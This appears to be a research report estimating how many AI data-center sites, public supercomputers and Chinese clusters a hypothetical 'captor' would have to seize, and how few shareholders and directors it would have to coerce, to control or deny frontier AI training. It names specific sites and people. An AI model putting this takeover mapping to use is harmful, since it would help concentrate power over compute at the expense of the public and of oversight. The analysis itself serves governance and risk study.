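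About 20 million H100e is therefore missing from the map. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) includes U.S. sites only if they will reach roughly 100 megawatts when complete, and uses a lower threshold elsewhere. It also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. A 100-megawatt site with Abilene's chips would have about 124,000 H100e, so the missing compute would fill at least 160 such sites. Some of it is probably in larger, older campuses, but many small sites must have far less than 124,000 H100e each.

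### The five largest sites

Epoch AI ranked these sites highest by compute in late November 2026. The shares are based on assumed totals of 17 million H100e on the map and 37 million worldwide.

| Site | Chip owner | Compute (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Share of mapped compute | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 | 6.0% | 2.8% |
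| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| All five | | 4,851,000 | 4,419 | 29% | 13% |

The five sites would have between 9% and 23% of the world's compute if coverage is within its 90% range. Their share of the mapped compute is more certain, because they also have 28% of the mapped power.

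Compute is much less concentrated by site than by firm. The five largest owners had 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, while the five largest sites have about 13%. Google, the largest owner, has no site in the top five.

The ranking changes quickly. In a version of the data from slightly earlier in November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e and ranked a Google campus in Pryor, Oklahoma, fifth with 637,000. Prometheus was not in that top five, although the June data had already put it at about 760,000, so at least some of the movement comes from revised estimates rather than construction.

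### How long does a training run take?

The size of a training run is the total number of operations the chips perform. Dividing it by the number of operations they manage each second gives the length of the run:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. The H100's peak speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second is for 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use. With 16-bit numbers, the chip is about half as fast, so the run takes about twice as long.

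The hardest input to find is the total number of operations in a frontier training run. The largest run Epoch AI lists is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest run at the end of 2026 will surely be bigger. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Seventeen months of growth at that pace would make the largest run about ten times the size of Grok 4's, or 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

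To finish such a run in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, a developer would need:

5 × 10²⁷ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 731,000 H100e

Fourfold growth would give about 530,000, and sixfold about 920,000. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the largest run two years later to use around 2.5 million H100e. Counting back one year at fivefold growth gives 500,000 for November 2026, which is close to the lower figure. So 731,000 is more likely too high than too low, but it's hard to make a better estimate without disclosures from the labs.

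At full size, and with all their chips on one run, the five sites would need this long:

| Site | Run as large as Grok 4's | Run ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 5 days | 50 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 7 days | 72 days |
| New Carlisle | 9 days | 89 days |
| Prometheus | 9 days | 95 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 10 days | 95 days |

These times are optimistic. According to Epoch AI, the buildings at a site may not share a network, and a single site often does many jobs for several customers. Colossus 2, for example, serves three AI developers. A captor could cancel the other jobs but couldn't quickly rewire buildings that were not designed to work as one cluster.

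### How many sites are large enough?

The number of sites needed depends heavily on the size of the training run. The site counts below combine the late-November ranking with the most recent figures for smaller sites, some of which date from June.

| Operations | H100e needed for 100 days | Sites at least that large |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 15,000 | Nearly every running site on the map |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 73,000 | More than 30 |
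| 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 200,000 | About 17, probably more |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 731,000 | 5 |
| 10²⁸ | 1,460,000 | 1 |

Training runs of the size in the table's first row were at the frontier less than two years ago. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Seizing a few sites could not prevent runs of that size.

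In mid-2026 sixteen sites had about 200,000 H100e or more. A site at Lake Mariner in New York State joined them at the end of October, when it grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Google's Goodnight site and Meta's site in Temple, Texas, should also have passed 200,000 by now if construction went to plan. Sites the researchers have added to the map since June could raise the count further.

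The count of five sites for a 5 × 10²⁷ run is sensitive to errors in the estimates, because three of the five are within 12% of the threshold. If every estimate were too high by a factor of 1.3, only Colossus 2 and Abilene would qualify. If every estimate were too low by the same factor, Pryor would also qualify, for a total of six.

A developer can also accept a slower run. At 200 days, the requirement falls to about 365,000 H100e, so Pryor and Fairwater Wisconsin also qualify. Amazon's site in Madison County, Mississippi, and the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia probably do too, for a total of nine. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The useful length of a run is limited, though, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first.

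A captor who only wants to train one model needs one site, but one who also has to do the research needs more. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. If that ratio still holds, the whole effort behind a 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run would take about two million H100e for a year. Colossus 2 and Abilene together have 2.5 million, so two sites would be enough. A captor who also obtained a lab's research results could skip much of the experimentation.

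To stop rivals from training a frontier model, a captor would have to seize five sites if a training run must fit on one site and finish in 100 days, or nine if rivals will wait 200 days. The count rises as builders finish new halls. Fairwater Wisconsin had about 450,000 H100 equivalents in the spring, and Epoch AI projects that it will have 890,000 in February 2027. Unless construction stopped, a captor who took today's five sites would have to seize a sixth within months.

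### Two sites in Memphis, fourteen for Google

SpaceX and Google distribute their compute very differently. More than 99% of SpaceX's mapped compute, or about 1.8 million H100e, is at the two Colossus sites near Memphis. Its only other site in the September data, a rented part of a building in Atlanta, has about 11,000 H100e.

In mid-2026, Google's mapped compute was equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, spread across 14 running campuses from Oregon to Ohio. Three more campuses were under construction. The largest campus, Pryor, had 17% of the total, and taking half would have meant seizing about five campuses.

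The public map shows nearly all of SpaceX's compute but is missing most of Google's. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and has bought many more chips since, so the 14 campuses had well under 40% of Google's total.

The count of Google's sites depends on whether nearby campuses are counted together. *Data Centers 2026* describes two big Google clusters, each spanning several campuses, one around Omaha and neighbouring Council Bluffs, Iowa, and the other around Columbus, Ohio. Epoch AI lists those campuses separately. In mid-2026 its entries for Columbus and New Albany added up to about 430,000 H100e, and those for Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs to about 380,000. Each group had more than Pryor did then, so if Google can train across a whole group, its largest site is a group of campuses spread across a region.

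### Training runs may outgrow the largest site

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months from August 2024 to June 2026, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The estimate depends on only ten data points. When the researchers randomly varied each point to reflect its uncertainty, most of the resulting estimates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for power doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more operations per watt.

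The largest site's share of the world's AI compute has grown. At the end of 2025, the largest site had about 470,000 H100e, or 2.9% of the 16 million then in operation. Colossus 2, the largest now, has about 4% of the current total.

Training runs have grown faster still. If they keep growing fivefold a year, a 100-day run would need about 1.8 million H100e by the middle of 2027. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will have roughly that much once its third building opens in early 2027, and no other site is likely to be much larger until the second half of that year. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should reach 3.7 million H100e around January 2028, but a run on the fivefold trend would need over 4 million by then.

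Construction could also fall behind these projections. In June the researchers expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have nearly a million H100e by mid-November. That would have put it in the top five sites, but it wasn't among them. In October Epoch AI also cut the site's projected final size from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e.

If frontier training runs keep growing at their historical rate, a single site will be too small for one within about a year. Developers would then have to accept longer runs, slow the growth, or train across several sites.

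### Linking distant sites

In the usual method of training across sites, each site holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After every step, the sites exchange their adjustments to the model and average them to keep the copies identical. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, every site has to send at least 16 trillion bits per step. A fibre network that carries 100 trillion bits a second can do this in about 0.16 seconds, which is short if a step takes several seconds.

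Distance between sites adds little delay, since light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. The main obstacles are the cost of the network and the difficulty of keeping so many machines synchronised when some of them fail. Adding sites also means processing more data in each training step, and beyond some point the extra data improves the model less and less.

Google has trained models across several data centers for years. Its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes training the largest one this way, in a run that outside estimates put at around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or a tenth of Grok 4's. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes the same approach with newer chips. Neither report gives the distance between the data centers, which may have been close together. Epoch AI considers clusters that span several campuses uncommon and notes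 that developers have demonstrated them only below frontier scale.

Microsoft wants to link sites that are much farther apart. In November 2025 it announced a dedicated fibre network to let Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin, about 1,100 kilometres apart, work on the same training jobs. It did not announce a finished run. The pair would have about 1.2 million H100e with the Wisconsin site at its spring level, more than Abilene. If they worked together without losses, they could complete a 5 × 10²⁷ run in about 60 days.

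Linking sites changes little for a captor who needs only one. It becomes useful once training runs become too large for any single site, or if the captor can capture only smaller ones. The captor then has to hold every linked site and the network between them for the whole run, and losing one site could slow or stop the work at the others.

Linking has a much larger effect on denial. Suppose each chip owner can link all of its own sites but can't pool them with anyone else's. The captor then has to leave every owner with less than 731,000 H100e. Using the latest available figure for each mapped site, that takes at least 15 seizures:

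| Chip owner | Mapped compute (million H100e) | Fewest sites to seize |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.0 | 4 |
| SpaceX | 1.8 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 1.7 | 2 |
| Amazon | 1.2 | 1 |
| Oracle | 1.1 | 1 |

Fifteen is a minimum, since some of the site figures are months old and the map is incomplete. Google is the clearest problem for the captor because it would still have millions of H100e after losing all its mapped campuses. That compute may be in older buildings with weaker connections, but the captor would still do better to take control of the company itself.

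### Training over the internet

If developers could train over ordinary internet connections, the captor would have to worry about every sizeable group of chips in the world. The method above doesn't work over such connections, because the sites would have to send 16 trillion bits after every step, which takes about four and a half hours at one billion bits a second.

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023) has each participant train alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging anything, which cut communication by a factor of 500 in its main experiments. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on one trillion tokens (pieces of text) with computers on three continents.

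A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For INTELLECT-1, that gives 6 × 10²² operations, about one eight-thousandth of Grok 4's total. A run with 100 times as many operations would still use only about 1% of Grok 4's total.

It is hard to take this method much further, partly because every participant has to hold a full copy of the model. Training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a trillion-weight model takes 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s. That rules out hobbyists and leaves companies, universities and small cloud providers. Copies that train alone for longer also drift further apart, so averaging them works less well. Slow or unreliable participants also hold up the rest.

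Small clouds could make denial impractical without solving all of these problems. They have better connections than homes and offices, and each may have thousands of chips in one place. A training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days needs about 2% of the world's compute. If the remaining owners could pool their chips efficiently, the captor would have to seize about 98% of the world's compute to prevent the run. The roughly 20 million H100e missing from the map are 27 times what the run needs.

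## How much compute do governments and universities hold?

Governments and universities own some of the compute missing from the site map, and seizing only the companies would not capture it. They probably hold 0.5% to 3% of the world's AI compute. None of the machines they have running is large enough for a frontier training run. Several governments are backing much bigger clusters, but most of that capacity doesn't exist yet, and companies will own or use a large part of it.

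### From 60% to 15% in six years

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of who owns large AI machines. Its dataset covers about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025. It includes a machine only if it had AI chips on a single campus and at least 1% of the performance of the largest AI supercomputer at the time. By March 2025, that threshold was about 2,000 H100e.

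The researchers searched Google for phrases such as "GPU cluster", 12 days of results at a time, and had a language model pick out the clusters' names and chip counts. More than 20,000 websites produced about 2,500 candidates, which they checked by hand. They also used the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. After removing planned machines, possible duplicates and doubtful entries, they had 470 machines for the analysis of ownership, including some from before 2019.

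A machine counts as private if a company owns it, and as public if a government body or university does. A mixed category covers machines with owners from both sectors, as well as private projects that got more than 25% of their funding from a government. Between 2019 and 2025, the public share of total performance fell from about 60% to about 15%, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The mixed category made up the remaining 5% or so in 2025.

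Governments kept building during this period, but companies built faster. The leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year and the leading private ones 2.7-fold, which compounds to about an eightfold difference over six years. The most expensive public machines cost about $600 million each, while the hardware in SpaceX's Colossus 1 cost an estimated $7 billion. Companies also build dozens of large machines, while governments usually build a few for research.

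Even the 15% is almost certainly too high. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and governments publish much more about their machines than companies do. Pilz and colleagues found 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips. If they found every public machine but only 10% to 20% of all capacity, the real public share was:

15% × 10% to 20% = 1.5% to 3%

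They must have missed some public machines, so the real share was probably a little higher than that.

The mixed category is a poor guide to who controls a cluster. A cluster that a company builds with a 30% government grant counts as mixed, while one built with a 20% grant counts as private, though the same company might run both.

### The largest public machines today

Public machines have fallen much further behind since the study. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that the November 2026 TOP500 list had 27 new systems, the fewest ever. The top five were LineShine in Shenzhen, three US national laboratory machines (El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora) and Germany's JUPITER Booster.

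The TOP500 ranking is a poor measure of AI compute. Taking part is voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to tie up a valuable machine to run its test. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones. Japan's Fugaku and Microsoft's Eagle get similar scores, but Eagle is nearly seven times as fast with 8-bit numbers.

LineShine is an extreme case because it has no GPUs (James, 2026, *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*). If it has the same ratio of 8-bit speed to TOP500 score as Fugaku, which also has no GPUs, it has only about 11,000 H100e. LineShine's processors are newer, so its ratio may be higher.

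| Machine | Holder | Compute (H100e) | Share of Colossus 2 | Share of the 731,000 H100e for a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 44,000 | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | 23,500 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 14,600 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| LineShine | National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, China | 11,000 (very rough) | 0.7% | 1.5% |

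The figures for El Capitan and Frontier come from Pilz and colleagues, who compared both machines with the H100 at 16-bit precision. This makes older chips look stronger than an 8-bit comparison would, because they gain less from switching to 8-bit numbers. JUPITER's figure assumes that each of its 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips is about as fast as an H100. Aurora's Intel chips are harder to convert to H100e, but if Aurora is about as large as El Capitan, the top five machines together have about 137,000 H100e, or 9% of Colossus 2.

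El Capitan had 22% of the computing performance of the largest private site in March 2025 and now has 3%. No machine in the table is as large as the largest private site in August 2024, a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which Epoch AI estimates at 80,000 H100e.

The other European machines are smaller. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's count of Nvidia chips in known clusters, ranks JUPITER as the largest public system with chips of the H100's generation. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, and Switzerland's Alps, which belongs to ETH Zurich, use the same type of chip, so each should have less than 23,500 H100e. They are probably among the largest machines that any university runs. Italy's Leonardo has older A100 chips, which are about a third as fast. All 41,208 A100s in the index together equal about 13,000 H100e.

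A typical university cluster is far smaller than these. Even one with 2,000 H100e, just enough to be included in the 2025 dataset, would have less than 0.3% of the compute a frontier run needs.

The dataset also allows a rough estimate of all public compute. It included 850,000 H100e in the United States, about 75% of its total, so it covered about 1.13 million H100e, of which about 170,000 were public. If the dataset covered all public compute and little has been added since, governments and universities hold about 0.5% of today's 37 million H100e. If it covered only half, and public compute has since grown 1.9-fold a year like the leading machines, they hold about one million H100e, or 3%. The record-low turnover on the TOP500 makes the lower half of this range more likely.

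### State-backed clusters are mostly plans

Governments are now supporting projects many times larger than El Capitan. The planned figures below count each Nvidia Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e, except the Stargate UAE figure, which is Epoch AI's projection.

| Project | Confirmed running (H100e) | Planned (H100e) | Planned size relative to Colossus 2 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox and Solstice, United States | None | 275,000 | 19% |
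| Stargate UAE | 0 in mid-November 2026 | 2,021,000 | 137% |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | None | Up to 1,500,000 | 102% |
| National Blackwell programme, South Korea | None | 650,000 | 44% |

The two American machines, Equinox and Solstice, are for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Equinox will have 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, but in July Air Street Press still listed both machines as announced or being installed. A smaller Energy Department machine, Lux, arrived in 2026 and entered the TOP500 at number 14, according to Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

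If Solstice opens at full size, it alone will have more compute than the low estimate for all the world's public machines. But Verdict reports that a public-private partnership is building it and that companies are contributing uses for it, so it won't be purely public. Oracle has also agreed to provide the department with computing from its own Nvidia chips, so anyone who seized Oracle would also control part of the government's supply.

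Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is further from public ownership. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names the Emirati AI company G42 as the likely chip owner and OpenAI as the user. Epoch AI projected that the first two buildings would open at the start of December 2026 with about 253,000 H100e. Its latest high-resolution satellite image is from November 2025, when both buildings were still under construction, so the opening date is quite uncertain.

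Epoch AI's projection of two million H100e by January 2028 looks optimistic. Export agreements reportedly allow G42, Oracle or both to buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, which is 250,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip. Reaching two million by 2028 would take much faster chips and probably a looser limit. The full plan is for 5 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), five times the capacity in the projection.

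Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, has announced up to 600,000 Blackwell chips. A single site holding all of them would be about as large as Colossus 2 is now. Air Street Press estimates that roughly 80% of the newest Nvidia chips in its index are in projects that exist only as announcements. That percentage is probably too high, because the index listed about 100,000 of these chips running worldwide in July, fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene alone. But the index is more likely to miss private clusters than a national project whose government wants publicity.

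Many more governments have smaller plans. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, tracks 185 government-backed AI projects, and about 109 of them (59%) involve infrastructure. Some of these only help researchers get access to computing, so the number of new sites must be lower.

### China's sites are large in power but short of chips

China had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023 (Hanso, 2025, *More than Meets the AI*), but companies own most of the large AI sites that researchers have identified there. The best-studied site belongs to Huawei, which also designs the chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the compute at this campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

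The campus has three zones with nearly identical buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips, so Cottier and Bye left them out. That left four buildings, three of them in operation. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower helped show which were running.

Judging by Huawei's sales figures, the three Horinger buildings had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 H100e, and a few thousand older ones. The estimated total was 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's compute at the time, or about 5.5% after Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 later in November.

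Low compute per megawatt, rather than a lack of electricity, holds Horinger back. The site has 170 megawatts of IT power in operation, about a seventh as much as Colossus 2, but gets only 40% as much compute from each megawatt. The fourth building should bring Horinger to 104,000 H100e in late December, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 in early 2028. A report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings is unconfirmed.

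Few other known Chinese sites are as large. Cottier and Bye thought only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's site in Wuhu and a site in Ulanqab that may belong to ByteDance. But in November, Epoch AI revised its view of the mix of chips at Wuhu and cut its estimate for the site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Another site in Ulanqab opened that month with 48,000 H100e.

Trivium China (2026) reported in May that projects already in operation accounted for only 7.46% of Inner Mongolia's planned investment in computing. The AI developer DeepSeek plans a cluster in the region with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode (2026). At the speed Epoch AI assumes for those chips at Horinger, they would add about 78,000 H100e. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and currently has no plans to train on them.

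### Does the captor's list get longer?

A captor who wants compute for its own use can ignore the public machines, since private sites offer far more in one place. If a frontier run has to fit on one site, the public machines also don't add to the number of sites a captor must seize to deny others such a run. That number stays at five for a 100-day run and nine for a 200-day run, because no public machine or known Chinese site comes near the 365,000 H100e that the 200-day run needs.

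The list does get longer for smaller runs. El Capitan and JUPITER would qualify for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Solstice would qualify for a run as large as Grok 4's, and Horinger just about does already. But the list for a run of that size already had more than 30 sites.

Even if pooled, all the public compute in the world would probably be less than the 731,000 H100e that a frontier run needs, though it would be enough at the top of the estimated range. Pooling it would mean linking machines that are in many countries, have different chips and are used for other work.

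The list also depends on who is seizing the compute. The Energy Department owns the El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora supercomputers, so someone who already controlled the US government would not need to seize them, while a foreign army would have to capture three laboratories in three states.

### Could any of them train a frontier model?

If a captor took the large private sites, El Capitan would need about four and a half years for a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, even if it used 8-bit numbers and did no other work. A run as large as Grok 4's would take five and a half months, or eleven months with 16-bit numbers. These times assume that El Capitan's AMD chips reach 40% of their peak speed, which may be optimistic because AMD's software for large training runs has lagged behind Nvidia's.

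Developers have trained notable models on public machines. Pilz and colleagues think the French company Mistral probably used Leonardo for Mistral Large, one of the 25 largest training runs known in March 2025. Mistral has since built its own cluster in France with 13,800 Blackwell chips (about 34,500 H100e), which makes it larger than JUPITER.

Solstice and the first two buildings of Stargate UAE could each finish a 5 × 10²⁷ run in about 290 days, but frontier runs will probably be larger by the time they are ready. Even if Stargate UAE reaches two million H100e in January 2028, it will have less than half of what a 100-day frontier run would need by then on the current trend. It also relies on American chips, and its intended user is one of the labs that the captor would probably have seized. HUMAIN's cluster could be large enough if it opened soon, but it too needs American export licences.

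China is the most plausible independent source, but only if it combines many sites. Horinger, Wuhu and the two Ulanqab sites have roughly 260,000 H100e between them, enough for a 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 280 days if they could work together without losing efficiency. Chinese companies own several times as much, but many of the other chips are in small clusters or far apart.

Wuhu is better suited to running an existing model. It has about 84,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were made for China and have about a seventh of the H100's computing speed. But the H20 has fast memory, and it performs about as well as an H100 on some inference work.

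## How many people control the companies that own the compute?

A captor who can make a company's leaders obey doesn't have to occupy its sites. Shareholders elect the board, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive's staff run the chips. Four people hold most of the shareholder votes at Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and SpaceX, which together owned about 39% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To reach half, the captor would also need Microsoft or Amazon, where no shareholder has close to a majority.

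### How founders keep control with a minority of the stock

An ordinary share usually carries one vote. Many technology companies also have a second class of shares with ten votes each, which the founders keep. Suppose a fraction f of the voting shares carries m votes each and the rest carry one. The special shares have a majority of the votes when m × f is greater than 1 − f, which means:

f > 1 ÷ (m + 1)

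With ten votes per share, the founders need just over one eleventh of the voting shares, or 9.1%.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists 5.82 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 836 million Class B shares with ten votes each, for a total of 14.18 billion votes. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares. Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin has 25.3%, which gives them a combined majority of 52.7% with 11% of the voting shares. Alphabet grants its staff a third class of stock that has no votes, so the awards don't dilute the founders' control.

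Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes at Meta and about 14% of the economic interest, according to a shareholder proposal in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, from PRI, a network of institutional investors. Other records roughly confirm the 61%. Meta (2026) reported that the shares represented at its May meeting carried 92.19% of all votes, which implies about 5.62 billion votes in total. *Meta AGM Results* puts Zuckerberg's votes at 3.42 billion, or 60.8% of that total.

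At the same meeting, shareholders voted on a proposal to end Meta's two-class share structure, and 26.5% of the votes were in favour. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, more than three-quarters of the other votes supported it, but his alone were enough to defeat it.

Elon Musk has an even larger majority at SpaceX. investingLive (2026) reports that before the company's stock market listing, he held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote Class B shares, giving him 85.1% of the votes. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from fund overseers that puts his control at 79%, with 42% of the equity. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class B holders alone also elect most of the board.

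More companies now list with multiple share classes. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States did so, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Alphabet's Class B shares turn into ordinary one-vote shares when their holder sells or transfers them, so a captor who forced Page and Brin to sign over all their voting shares would get only about 10% of the votes. A captor who instead dictated how the two men voted would control the full 52.7%, but would have to keep them in place and obedient for as long as the votes mattered.

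### Who holds the votes at the six largest companies?

The compute shares below are for the end of 2025. The board sizes and votes for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are approximate figures from 2025, and the rest are from 2026.

| Chip owner | Share of AI compute | Directors | Largest individual shares of the votes | Fewest people with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 25.0% | 10 | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% | 2 |
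| Microsoft | 17.5% | About 12 | None above a few percent | No small group |
| Amazon | 12.5% | About 12 | Jeff Bezos, under 10% | No small group |
| Meta | 11.3% | 12 | Zuckerberg, about 61% | 1 |
| Oracle | 5.0% | About 14 | Larry Ellison, about 40% | No one person |
| SpaceX | 2.8% | 9 | Musk, about 85% | 1 |

The figure of 12 for Meta comes from Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc*, and the nine for SpaceX from RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*.

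Ellison comes close to controlling Oracle. If the holders of 80% of the other shares voted, he would need only about one in twelve of their votes for a majority. He therefore usually gets his way, but he could lose if nearly everyone else opposed him.

At Microsoft and Amazon, a captor would have to win over many investment funds to choose the directors. The asset manager BlackRock last reported holding 6.1% of Alphabet's ordinary shares, and Vanguard, another asset manager, had 8.5% before it split its reporting among several subsidiaries in January 2026. If the two held similar fractions of Microsoft, they would have about 15% together, and the captor would need another 35% from many smaller holders. Such a campaign happens in public and takes months, so pressuring seven of Microsoft's directors would be quicker.

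### Three boards or ten people for half of the compute

Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon together owned 55% of the world's AI compute, so control of their three boards would be enough to control more than half of it. A majority would take six directors at Alphabet and about seven at each of the other two, or about 20 people in all. The number could be lower if some directors were absent, because a board can usually act by a majority of those present.

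Counting the people whose own votes decide control gives a different result:

| Controlling holders | Running total of people | Running share of AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Page and Brin (Alphabet) | 2 | 25.0% |
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | 3 | 36.3% |
| Musk (SpaceX) | 4 | 39.1% |
| Ellison (Oracle), if 40% is enough | 5 | 44.1% |

Even with Ellison included, these people's combined share is less than half of the world's compute. Adding CoreWeave's 4.3%, regardless of who controls it, would raise the total only to 48.4%. SpaceX has grown quickly since then, and its mapped sites now have about 5% of the world's compute. If the other shares were unchanged, that would raise the total for the five people in the table only to about 46%.

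The captor therefore has to add a company that nobody controls. The smallest combination is Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and seven Microsoft directors. On paper, these ten people could decide how 53.8% of the world's AI compute is used. With Amazon in place of Microsoft, the captor would also need Musk, for a total of 11 people.

Page and Brin also have to agree. A captor who controlled only Page's votes, with Brin opposed, would need about 48% of all the remaining votes to win. Denial takes far more people under any of these assumptions, because it requires capturing more than 20 firms, most of which have their own boards.

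The companies aren't fully separate either. IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* lists a Google executive, Donald Harrison, among SpaceX's directors.

### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their compute at the end of 2025, so their boards add little to the counts above. The boards still control model weights and rental contracts, and neither company has an ordinary controlling shareholder.

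A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025, with another $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a single Class N share would let the Foundation keep control of the company's board even if it sold its 26% stake. Buying all the Foundation's equity and share rights would therefore not give a captor control of the board.

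The captor would have to win over the Foundation's directors. There are 11, and nine also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under its new structure. The other two are Zico Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation had a year to add a director who served only the nonprofit, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks before the deadline.

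Six directors are a majority of the Foundation's board. If a captor chose six of the nine who sit on both boards, those six might also control the company's board. The membership can change quickly. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Nubank and BNY, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026.

### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of stock

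Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before its November listing, describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
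| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The Class F share is the extreme form of founder control because its votes don't depend on how much stock the founders own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. By those figures, each founder owns about 1.4% of the company and all seven together own about 10%.

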